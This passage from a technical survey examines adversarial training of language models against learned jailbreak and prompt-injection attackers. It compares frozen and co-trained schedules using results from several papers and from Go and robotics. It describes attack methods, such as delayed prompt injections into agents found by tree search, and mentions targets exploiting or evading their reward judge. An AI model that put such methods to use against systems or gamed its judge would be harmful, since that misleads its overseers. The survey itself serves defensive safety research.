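The argument covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could send them. But it applies only to the average reward over the target's randomly sampled replies. Suppose the target answers an unused prompt safely nine times in ten, for a reward of 0.5, and unsafely the tenth time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is +0.35, which the theorem can permit. *MAGIC* rules this out by requiring a best response to every prompt, including unused ones. Since a refusal earns at least 0, a best response never includes a reply with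 a negative reward.

That stronger guarantee holds only without the KL penalty, which *MAGIC* switches off. With the penalty, the best target keeps some chance, possibly tiny, of writing anything the reference model might write.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues explain in their appendix. It would apply equally to a target that reached equilibrium through alternating updates, simultaneous updates or double oracle. Liu and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to train both sides, but it doesn't establish their claim that freezing either one breaks the adaptation needed to reach equilibrium.

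### When the order of updates would not matter

Paulus and colleagues make an argument about AdvGame that bears more directly on schedules. Leaving aside the original request behind each prompt, the target facing a fixed attacker maximises

$$\sum_x \rho(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

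where $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the attacker sends prompt $x$. Suppose the target is a huge table with a separate entry for each prompt, and training can adjust each entry without touching the others. Then the bracket for a prompt depends on that prompt's entry alone. The attacker's probability multiplies the bracket, so it changes how much the prompt counts but not which answers are best. Every prompt has one best distribution of answers, whoever the attacker is. Given those answers, the attacker also has one best strategy, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

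This imaginary target is the double guard extended to every possible prompt. With unlimited capacity, and with training that covered every prompt often enough, it would learn the same answers whether the attacker was frozen, alternated with the target or changed at every step. It would also learn them from a long enough list of random prompts. So if the schedule affects a real target's robustness, it must do so by changing which prompts training covers, what the target forgets or how it generalises.

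Coverage means which prompts the target is trained on. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different 20-token prompts, so a training run can include only a tiny fraction of them. A frozen attacker keeps sampling from the same region of prompts. Updating it can shift its sampling toward prompts on which the target still fails.

Forgetting happens because a language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. An update that improves one answer can make another worse, and this damage can build up during a long phase against a single attacker. Shared weights also allow the model to generalise, so a target trained on thousands of attacks can resist others it wasn't trained on. How far this resistance extends may depend on the variety of training attacks, which the schedule also influences.

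Other assumptions fail as well. A phase of ten or fifteen steps only roughly approximates a best response. The target may not learn from a prompt it visits, since GRPO produces no signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. The judge also makes mistakes, so an equilibrium that is safe by the judge's standard may still be unsafe.

The target's best answer can depend on the attacker. Paulus and colleagues write the best answer as a function of the prompt and the original request, but the target sees only the prompt. If an attacker turned a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt, the best reply would depend on how often that prompt came from each request. The AdvGame attacker's reward encourages such prompts, and only the check on preserved meaning limits them.

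### Image classifiers: attacks made on fixed models

Researchers ran into these problems in other fields before they trained language models this way. In image recognition, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that a target could lower its training loss by weakening the attack. Earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had used a fast single-step attack, which uses the target's weights to compute once which pixel changes should raise its loss, then makes those changes. Training could therefore make the computed direction misleading without making the classifier robust. An Inception v3 classifier trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images under the single-step attack. When the researchers added a small random step before the computation, the error rose to 64.8%.

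To remedy this, they generated some of the attacks against other, fixed classifiers, which the target could not influence. For each batch, they randomly chose which model to attack from among the current target and the fixed classifiers.

| Attacks used in training | Error on clean images | Error under single-step attack on the target itself | Highest error under attacks made on unseen classifiers |
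|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Made on the current target only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Also made on two fixed classifiers | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Also made on three fixed classifiers | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Using the two fixed classifiers cut the error in the last column from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third barely helped, and it made the target weaker against attacks computed from its own weights, because it trained on fewer of them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore credit most of the benefit to separating the attack from the target, and only a little to greater variety.

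A larger classifier trained by this method placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, classifying 95.3% of attacked images correctly. But later that year, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reported a newer attack, computed on six other classifiers at once. More than 40% of its examples fooled the target from the last row of the table. The method had never protected against multi-step attacks computed on the target itself.

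So fixed sources of attack helped where the alternative was a weak attack that the target could disable. Madry and colleagues address the same problem with a stronger attack on the current target, which takes more compute. An attacker that is a separate language model doesn't compute its prompts from the target's weights, so the target can't disable it in the same way, though it can still deny the attacker any reward by refusing everything.

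### Robots: one attacker or several

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, alternates between training a simulated robot and training a second learner that pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argued that training against one attacker can be insufficient. In their example, a robot walks east while the attacker blows wind from the north or the south. If the attacker settles on one direction, the robot learns to brace against it and may become unstable when the wind stops or turns. The attackers usually used in robotics can't represent a strong wind that comes from either side with equal probability, which is the even mix in the two-attack game.

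Their method trains a population. One attacker, drawn at random, disturbs the robot's movements in each trial, and after each batch of trials all the models update. The attackers differ only through their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The researchers kept the total amount of simulation constant, so each member of a larger population got less practice. They then tested the robots, without an attacker, under combinations of friction that had not occurred in training. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better:

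| Simulated robot | No attacker | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of attackers helped a great deal on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, training against five attackers worked no better than training against one. In Hopper tests with up to eleven attackers, performance peaked at about three attackers.

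Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped attackers between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Robots trained against one attacker had a serious weakness despite their high reward at the end of training: they scored very badly against attackers from the other runs. Robots trained against three attackers generally coped with unfamiliar ones. All these robots were trained on the same simultaneous schedule, so the gain came from the number of attackers. The researchers do not settle whether several attackers help because they approximate the equilibrium mix or because at least one of them is more likely to be strong.

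### StarCraft: a league of past players

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used stored opponents on a large scale. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) froze a copy of each player at intervals and added it to a league. The main players played about half their games against these past players, more often against those they still lost to. Many of their other games were against current opponents. Separate players called exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main players.

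AlphaStar's league resembles fictitious play, except that the player trains more often against past opponents that still beat it. This concentrates practice on what the player has forgotten or never learned. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on StarCraft II's official ladder.

### Go: nine rounds of attack and defence

The closest precedent for training in rounds comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above human level. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat it by capturing a large ring of its stones. The attacker otherwise plays so weakly that it loses to amateurs. KataGo's developer then started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions of this kind, and KataGo gradually became immune to the attacker. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker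 against the improved KataGo, and the attacker started winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to get ahead of the attacker by repeating the process for nine rounds:

1. Freeze the latest attacker. Fine-tune the target, with 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levels off.
2. Freeze the target. Fine-tune the attacker until it wins most games or reaches a compute limit.
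3. Return to step 1.

The target soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on. The final target still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The researchers attribute this to a store of training data large enough to hold games from every round.

KataGo still lost to new attacks after rounds of training against learned attackers. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games even when the target searched 65,536 positions before each move. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate targets, trained with less than 5% of the target's training compute, won 81% of games when the target searched 512 positions. The target's training did make attacks harder, since this attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions, where the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo.

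Nearly all the successful attacks used rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside. A person who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others. The target still resisted every version it had encountered but failed on the next, so the problem was poor generalisation, not cycling. Training already used replay.

Tseng and colleagues didn't vary the length of the phases, so their experiment doesn't show that another schedule would have done better. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the target, which limited how many attacks the target could learn from. The researchers suggest finding attacks with less compute, or using methods such as PSRO that might discover the rings during ordinary training.

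KataGo's developer has added positions from new attacks to the program's training. Another fine-tuned attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, again at 65,536 positions per move. Defence should be easier in Go than in a language model, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and better defence need not make ordinary play worse. A language model's attacker can write any text, and a target that refuses more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests.

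## Why freezing the target may keep attacks realistic, and when it does not

A learned attacker can write prompts that no user would send, and training on these may do little to prepare the target for real inputs. One argument for freezing the target is that the attacker is then under less pressure to move away from ordinary text. This argument has some force, but it applies to only one of the three changes that people call "distribution shift" in this kind of training.

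### Drift, staleness and side effects

Attack drift occurs when the attacker's prompts become less like the inputs the target would meet in real use. An attacker might begin with plain questions about picking locks and end with pages of invented legal jargon around the same question. Staleness is a mismatch between the attacks in training and the prompts on which the current target fails. The lock questions go stale once the target handles them well, even if they sound natural. Side effects are changes in the target's behaviour on ordinary prompts, such as starting to refuse when a customer asks how a lock works.

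A frozen target has no side effects, because its weights don't change. Freezing may also limit drift, for reasons given below. But freezing makes staleness worse once the target resumes training, because every attack collected during the freeze was aimed at the old version.

A fixed set of attacks can go stale quickly. *CoDeL* (2026), a system that trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, includes a run that used only the original attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, so the target had little left to learn in later rounds. When the attacker kept adapting, the rate took ten rounds to fall from 29.4% to 3.2%. Each rate was measured on the attacks in use at the time, so the faster fall is a sign that the fixed attacks were exhausted, not that the target was more robust.

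Side effects vary widely between models and methods. After adversarial training by Paulus and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.8%. The same method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 100% to 94.4%. Llama's score on Arena-Hard, where a judge model rates answers to general requests, rose from 33.6 to 41.0. When the same researchers trained Llama with the public code for Self-RedTeam, that score fell to 13.6. In Tava's three co-training runs, the final targets refused at most two more of 56 harmless prompts than the original did.

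Adversarial training can also leave ordinary performance intact. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Training on three rounds of attacks raised the time that contractors needed to find a failure with the researchers' editing tool from 13 minutes to 26. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries before and after this training. Side effects matter most for widely used models, such as the production models that OpenAI now trains with a learned attacker called GPT-Red.

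### How a moving target can cause drift

The case for freezing follows from the formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write it with the target inside the reward. In the notation of the previous section,

$$\rho^*(x) \;\propto\; \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R_\pi(x)/\beta\big), \qquad R_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

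Here $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference attacker, usually the model before attack training, and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The expected score $R_\pi(x)$ depends on the target $\pi$, so every update to the target can change the best attacker. If the target stays fixed, training moves toward the same best attacker throughout.

The direction of the move depends on which failures the update repairs. For any two prompts,

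$$\frac{\rho^*(x_1)}{\rho^*(x_2)} = \frac{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_\pi(x_1)-R_\pi(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

so only the difference between their success rates matters. An update that lowered every success rate by the same amount would leave the best attacker where it was. Drift occurs when the target improves on ordinary prompts and stays weak on strange ones. That is a likely outcome early in training, when most of the attacks are still ordinary.

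Suppose that all prompts fall into three types, ordinary, unusual and bizarre, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the reference attacker's output. They succeed against the original target 30%, 50% and 60% of the time. A first patch lowers the rates for ordinary and unusual prompts to 2% and 10% but leaves bizarre prompts at 60%. A second patch lowers that last rate to 5%. These invented numbers give the following attackers:

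| Attacker | Ordinary | Unusual | Bizarre | Success rate | KL distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, original target | 90% | 9% | 1% | 32% | 0 |
| Best for the original target, $\beta=0.1$ | 51% | 38% | 11% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Best after the first patch, $\beta=0.1$ | 20% | 5% | 75% | 46% | 2.9 |
| Best after the second patch, $\beta=0.1$ | 81% | 18% | 1% | 3% | 0.04 |
| Best for the original target, $\beta=0.05$ | 9% | 50% | 41% | 52% | 2.2 |

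The best attacker against the original target writes ordinary prompts half the time. After the first patch, three quarters of its prompts are bizarre, even though the reference attacker and the penalty are the same. Freezing the target at its original version would have avoided this shift.

The developer would also have missed the failures that remain. An attacker that adapts after the first patch succeeds 46% of the time, because its prompts drift toward what the target still gets wrong. If it kept its earlier mix of prompts, it would succeed only 12% of the time.

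After the second patch, the attacks return almost to the reference mix, because bizarre prompts no longer offer a large advantage. So updating the target doesn't have to push attacks steadily further from ordinary text. But in practice there are many kinds of bizarre prompt, and a target that has learned to resist one kind may still fail on the next. If it does, the attacker moves from one kind to another without returning to ordinary text.

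### How much drift the penalty permits

The KL penalty limits drift even when the target moves. An attacker that never left the reference model would pay no penalty, so the best attacker must gain at least as much reward as it pays:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho^*}\big[R_\pi(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{ref}}}\big[R_\pi(x)\big] \;\le\; 1$$

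The last step holds for rewards between 0 and 1, so the best attacker's distance from the reference is at most $1/\beta$, whatever the target does. At $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Within that limit, an attacker could write only prompts of a type that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 attempts. At $\beta=0.005$, the value in Tava's experiments, the limit is 200 nats, which rules out almost nothing, because the attacker could then write only prompts of a type that the reference model would produce once in about $10^{87}$ attempts.

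The middle part of the inequality is more informative because it includes the target. In the example, ordinary prompts already work against the original target, so the best attacker gains only 9 percentage points of success over the reference attacker, which caps its distance from the reference at 0.9 nats. After the first patch, the gain is 43 points and the cap is 4.3 nats.

GRPO loosens the limit by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group. If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the gap between success and failure grows from 1 to about 3. This has roughly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three, which would raise the limit at $\beta=0.1$ from 10 nats to 30. The division can magnify differences between graded scores much more. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a trivial improvement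 can outweigh a large penalty.

With success-or-failure rewards, normalisation also interacts with the schedule. As the target improves, the attacker's successes become rarer and each gets a larger advantage, while the weight of the penalty stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues also normalise several rewards separately and then rescale their sum across the whole batch, so the nominal $\beta$ is an even poorer guide to how far their attacker can go.

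The limit doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where a judge compares pairs of attacks instead of giving scores between 0 and 1. In the usual model behind DPO, the probability that one attack beats another depends on the difference between their hidden rewards. If the judge always prefers the first attack, that difference is infinite. Paulus and colleagues therefore don't get the same limit on their attacker just by using $\beta=0.1$, the value Bullwinkel and colleagues use for theirs.

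### When a frozen target still produces strange attacks

Freezing the target fixes which attacks the attacker converges toward, but those attacks can still be bizarre. In the last row of the table, the target is the original one and the penalty $\beta$ is halved, and 41% of the attacks are bizarre. Changing $\beta$ can thus matter about as much as changing the target.

The length of the run also matters, because an attacker starts at its reference model and needs many updates to get near the optimum. A short run may produce natural prompts only because it ended early. A longer run gives the attacker time to find its target's quirks. Perez and colleagues kept their chatbot frozen throughout, and with a weak penalty, their attacker came to ask about being invisible in most of its questions. Updating the chatbot would have removed the reward for asking about this.

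It also matters which target the developer freezes. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write reading-comprehension questions that a model would answer wrongly. They did this with three models of increasing strength, each frozen while people wrote questions against it. They then asked three other people to answer each question, and counted it as answerable if at least one gave the intended answer. The answerable share fell from 88.0% with the weakest model to 85.4% and then 82.6% with the strongest. The stronger the frozen model, the worse models trained on the resulting questions did on ordinary questions.

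These attackers were human, but a strong target plausibly leaves learned attackers few ordinary failures to find too, whether or not the target is still changing. This creates a conflict for developers, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers trained against a relatively strong frozen target produced attacks that worked better on other models.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have compared how realistic a learned attacker's prompts remain when the target is frozen and when it is still being trained. The claim that freezing keeps attacks realistic therefore rests on the argument above, with some indirect evidence for and against it.

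The closest comparison for language models is Tava's pair of runs, one with a frozen target and one with an updated target. Tava recorded the attacker's KL distance from its base model at every update. Over the first twelve updates, the distance stayed below 3 in both runs, apart from a few spikes. The largest spike was 2,562, at the second update of the frozen-target run. The updated-target run reached 390 at the same update, but its target hadn't been updated yet, so the two runs had identical settings and freezing can't explain the difference. The KL estimate can also become very large when a few tokens become very unlikely under the updated attacker, so a spike doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks had become strange.

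By the end, attacks averaged 418 characters against the frozen target and 311 against the updated target, compared with 221 for the untrained attacker. In both runs, more than 80% of the late attacks began with the same four words. None of this suggests that freezing kept the attacker closer to its starting point, but there was only one run of each kind, and length is a poor measure of realism. Tava's validity check isn't a good measure of it either, because it accepts any attack of 20 to 1,499 characters that doesn't begin with a stock refusal, even a string of random words.

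*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) made a more direct comparison, with people as the attackers. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, one group of workers wrote sentences to fool a frozen model, a second wrote them to fool a model retrained after each round, and a third wrote them without any model. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages.

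| | No model | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Share that passed other workers' checks | 70% | 65% | 63% |

The grammatical complexity of people's sentences stayed about the same against the frozen model but increased steadily against the updated one. Updating the model did make people write less like they otherwise would, as the argument for freezing predicts.

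Yet this didn't make the data worse for training. The researchers tested the resulting models on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model. The model trained on sentences from the updated condition was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, although ordinary sentences had been better for the first four rounds. The researchers also trained a different kind of model on all 20 rounds and found the same order, with 83.1% accuracy for ordinary sentences, 84.6% for the frozen condition and 85.8% for the updated condition.

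Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for learned attackers. First, other workers checked every sentence, which kept nonsense out of the data. Second, the expert sentences concerned the same ten passages as the training data. On test sets with other passages, all three conditions did about equally well.

The example prompts that Yun and colleagues print are also evidence against a simple link between updating the target and getting strange attacks. Against a fixed target, an earlier method settled on near-copies of one request, such as "Research methods to locate the home address of someone's neighbor." When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the target at intervals, the attacker found a wider range of prompts, including "Is it wrong to dislike someone from a different race?", which is, if anything, more natural to type. A few chosen examples prove little, but these show that an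 attacker can respond to an updated target by switching to another ordinary topic instead of using stranger wording.

### Other ways to keep attacks realistic

A developer who wants realistic attacks can ask for them directly, and most systems include some way of doing so. These methods differ in how they define realism and in how an attacker can get around them.

Paulus and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both use faithfulness checks, which stop the attacker from changing the subject. But a prompt can keep the meaning of the original request and still be very odd, as when a harmful request is rewritten as a rhyming court transcript.

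**Rewarding predictable text.** Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, put the likelihood of the attack into the reward. Their attacker adds a line to a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target, a frozen text-continuation model, writes what comes next. With $s$ for the conversation, $x$ for the attacker's line and $y$ for the target's continuation, the reward is

$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x,y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log \pi(x \mid s)}{|x|}$$

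The function $u$ is a safety model's estimate that the text is unsafe, first for the continuation alone and then for both lines together. The last term is the average log probability per token that the target itself gives to the attacker's line. Its negative is the log perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable. The weights $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with $\gamma=0.25$, the results were:

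| Source of attacks | Log perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| *ASTPrompter* | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Human-written attacks | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% |

The trained attacker was far more successful than the others, and its text was nearly as predictable as the untrained model's. Lowering $\gamma$ made the attacker more successful but its text less predictable, so the developer can use $\gamma$ to choose how to trade one against the other.

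Freezing the target has a separate purpose here, because the target also scores the likelihood of each line. If its weights changed, the same line could receive a different score from one round to the next. A developer could get the same stability by scoring with a separate frozen copy and training the target freely.

The table also shows that predictable isn't the same as realistic. People wrote the attacks in the fourth row, yet the model predicted them less well than the machine-written ones. Hardy and colleagues used their attacks to train a small model, GPT-2, which roughly halved the average unsafety score of its replies to a learned attacker, from 0.160 to 0.076. But they didn't train a second copy on less predictable attacks, so the benefit may have come from training on attacks of any kind.

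**Relying on a small language model.** Any model that rates how natural a prompt is can itself be fooled. The Redwood Research group behind the story classifier also tried automated searches for text that a generator would rate as likely and the classifier would rate as harmless. According to a former member of the team, when the generator was small and its threshold badly set, the search often returned seemingly random words that met both criteria, which made them adversarial examples for the generator as well as the classifier. The former member added that these attacks hadn't seemed to improve adversarial training much. This is an informal recollection, without published numbers. The KL penalty has a similar weakness, because it keeps attacks close to what the reference model rates as likely, and such text is natural only where that model's probabilities are sound.

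**Limiting the edits.** For their published experiments, Ziegler and colleagues gave contractors a tool for revising a story. Clicking on a word showed replacements that a language model rated plausible in that position, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Contractors could still type anything, and other people labelled the results. A stricter version would let an automated attacker change only a few positions in a real input. The rest of the input would stay genuine, but the attacker would miss every attack that needs a different structure.

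**Building attacks from a description of real use.** In *ASTRA*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied coding assistants and defined a realistic prompt as one within the assistant's intended work. They listed dimensions of coding requests, such as task, programming context and type of security flaw, and generated prompts from combinations of these. Searching for combinations on which a given target fails can change the mix of requests but not their general character. The researchers chose the dimensions by hand, so the prompts may not cover some kinds of real request.

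Yun and colleagues return the attacker to its reference model after each update to the target, so drift can't build up from one round to the next. This helps only because each round ends before the attacker reaches its optimum. In theory, that optimum doesn't depend on where the attacker starts, so an attacker trained all the way to it would be the same with or without the reset.

AdvGame's exponential moving average (EMA) copies of the weights come from a method that generates text from a mixture of the trained model and the reference model. That mixture would keep both sides closer to ordinary text, but an average of recent weights only approximates it. The AdvGame paper also doesn't make clear how far the copies lag behind the latest weights.

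Unlike all of these, ordinary data leaves the attacks as they are and protects the target from side effects. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform where people write examples to fool models, recommends mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones in training because adversarial collection shifts the distribution. It also recommends testing on both. To keep the target from evading the judge by switching languages, Bullwinkel and colleagues also give no reward to a reply to an English request if more than 30% of the reply's letters are non-Latin.

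### What realism costs

All these methods assume that realistic attacks are the ones worth training on. Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that legitimate users are more likely to run into realistic failures. They also report that recent defences easily stopped 17 published attacks, most of which used an unrealistic context, such as asking a coding assistant to write fiction. They accept that an adversary could still use such requests, but expect models to get better at rejecting them.

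Results from Paulus and colleagues suggest that training against natural-language attacks also helps against unreadable ones, but much less. They attacked their finished Qwen model with PAIR, which uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, and with GCG, which uses the target's gradients to assemble strings of tokens that are often unreadable. Training had cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%, but GCG's only from 61.6% to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues deliberately restrict their method to natural language and rely on filters that block high-perplexity text to handle other attacks.

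Such a filter can catch gibberish but not a fluent prompt that is out of place for the product. A coding assistant can reasonably refuse a request for a short story, but a general-purpose assistant gets such requests often. A jailbreak written as fiction is therefore realistic input for a general-purpose assistant, and the attacker should be free to write it.

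## Experiments that freeze one side and measure the target's robustness

The most direct test of a schedule is to train the same target twice, once against an attacker that keeps adapting and once against a fixed one, and then attack both targets the same way. Several groups have run roughly this comparison, and in most cases the target ended up more robust when the attacker adapted. But training against the fixed attacker usually produced most of the improvement, and some other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker adapted.

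### What a fair comparison needs

The two runs should use either the same number of target updates or the same total compute. Matching target updates isolates the effect of the attacker's adaptation. Matching total compute is the practical comparison for a developer, who could use the compute saved by fixing the attacker to train the target further. A stopping rule can make the runs unequal on both measures. *CoDeL*, for example, ends training early if the attack success rate (ASR) on its training attacks stays below 5% for five rounds, so a run with easy attacks may get less training.

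Each schedule also needs several runs with different random seeds. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one variant of their system with three seeds, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% with a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points, so a single run could easily have landed near 15% or 50%.

The same judge should score both targets. Ideally, a different judge should supply the training rewards, because a target can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that trains it. *MAGIC* uses the safety classifier Qwen3Guard both to supply training rewards and to score most of its tests.

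The test attacks should be held out from training, and some should be adaptive.

The comparison also has to cover over-refusal. Paulus and colleagues tested the public model from *Lifelong Safety Alignment*, another system that trains both sides. Only 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded against it, but it answered only 11.2% of the benchmark's harmless ones. The cleanest way to compare two targets that differ on both measures is to adjust the helpfulness reward until they refuse harmless prompts equally often, then compare their ASRs. None of the experiments below does this.

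### Fixed attackers against adapting ones

In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the target, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, as an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. The attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, and can put harmful material in any of them. The target earns reward for staying safe and for completing the legitimate part of the task. In the main run, both models update at every step. In the comparison run, the attacker still writes new tasks, but its weights stay frozen after fine-tuning on about 20,000 example tasks, half of them adversarial.

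The table lists this experiment with three others. DAN is a collection of human-written role-play jailbreaks, and MSB tests attacks that reach an agent through its tools. Numbers are comparable within a row but not between studies.

| Study and test | ASR, untrained target | ASR, fixed attacker | ASR, adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
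| Paulus and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Paulus and colleagues, DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, MSB | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| *CoDeL*, AgentDojo | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| *MAGIC*, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

For Wang and colleagues, the last column shows a run without their task-weighting method, because the fixed-attacker run doesn't use it either. Their full system does even better, at 17.8% and 31.3%.

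In every experiment outside *MAGIC*, training against an adapting attacker gave the target a lower ASR than training against a fixed one, but the fixed attacker achieved about 70% to 98% of the same improvement. Co-training looks better if one counts the remaining failures. On WildJailbreak, training against the adapting attacker of Paulus and colleagues left half as many as training against the fixed one.

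The word "fixed" means different things in these experiments. Paulus and colleagues trained their fixed attacker only to put its output in the right format, but they instruct it to rewrite each harmful request creatively so that the target is more likely to comply, so it still supplies new jailbreaks at every step. The fixed attackers in Wang and colleagues' experiments and in *MAGIC* had already been trained on attacks. In *CoDeL*, the fixed attacker is the set of ready-made attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark rather than a model.

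None of the four studies appears to have frozen an attacker after reinforcement learning had made it strong against the target. Their comparisons therefore don't separate two possible advantages of co-training, which are that the attacker becomes stronger and that it adapts as the target changes. To separate them, a developer could train the attacker fully against the original target, freeze it, and then train the target against it.

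The size of the gaps is uncertain too. Paulus and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between seeds. Suppose they vary as much as those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose full system had standard deviations of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points. That is about the size of the 8.1-point gap on WildJailbreak and larger than the 4.7-point gap on DAN.

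Wang and colleagues report a spread over three runs, and on Agent-SafetyBench it is much smaller than the gap between the scores, 31.01 ± 0.33 against 22.91 ± 0.35. But the untrained model has a spread of 0.51 on the same test, which cannot come from differences in training. The three runs may therefore be repeated tests of one trained model. If so, a second training run could differ by much more.

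The benefit also depends on the test. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, the harm score was 30.0 with the fixed attacker and 6.5 with Wang and colleagues' full system. On AgentDojo, the ASR was nearly the same, at 6.7% with the fixed attacker and 6.2% with the full system.

### Why the training curves mislead

In *CoDeL*, the attack success rate (ASR) fell much faster in training on the fixed attacks. This does not show that fixed attacks are better for training, because each training curve covers only the attacks in use at the time, and the fixed ones soon stopped working.

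In a third run, the researchers froze the target and let only the attacker adapt, and the attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. This rise is easier to interpret because only better attacks could have caused it.

The held-out AgentDojo tasks allow a fair comparison of the targets, and on them the ranking reverses. The co-trained target had an ASR of 4.2%, against 9.7% for the one trained on fixed attacks. It also completed more tasks when nobody attacked it (77.9% against 70.4%) and more often completed the task under attack without following the malicious instruction (83.1% against 76.2%).

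Adaptation wasn't the only difference between the two runs, however. The attacker in *CoDeL* is a large language model, GLM-5.2, whose weights never change. It adapts through a search:

1. For each task, the system keeps a tree whose branches stand for the point at which to insert the malicious text, the method of attack and the exact wording.
2. It picks a branch that has often succeeded or that it has seldom tried, and GLM-5.2 writes a new attack there.
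3. It runs the attack against the current target and updates the branch's record, which carries over to later rounds.

The search also favours delayed attacks, where the agent works normally for several steps before it does something harmful. Without that preference, the ASR in the frozen-target run levelled off near 51.0%. The co-trained target therefore received attacks from a capable writer, many of them delayed, while the other target received AgentDojo's blunt commands. Running the search once against the original target and keeping the resulting attacks fixed would have supplied similar attacks without the adaptation, but the published ablations don't include such a run.

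### When the fixed attacker gives the lower ASR

*MAGIC* is the exception in the table, and its other measurements help explain why. The last column, AlpacaEval 2, shows how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests over GPT-4 Turbo's.

| How Qwen2.5-7B was trained | WildJailbreak ASR | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
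|---|---|---|---|---|
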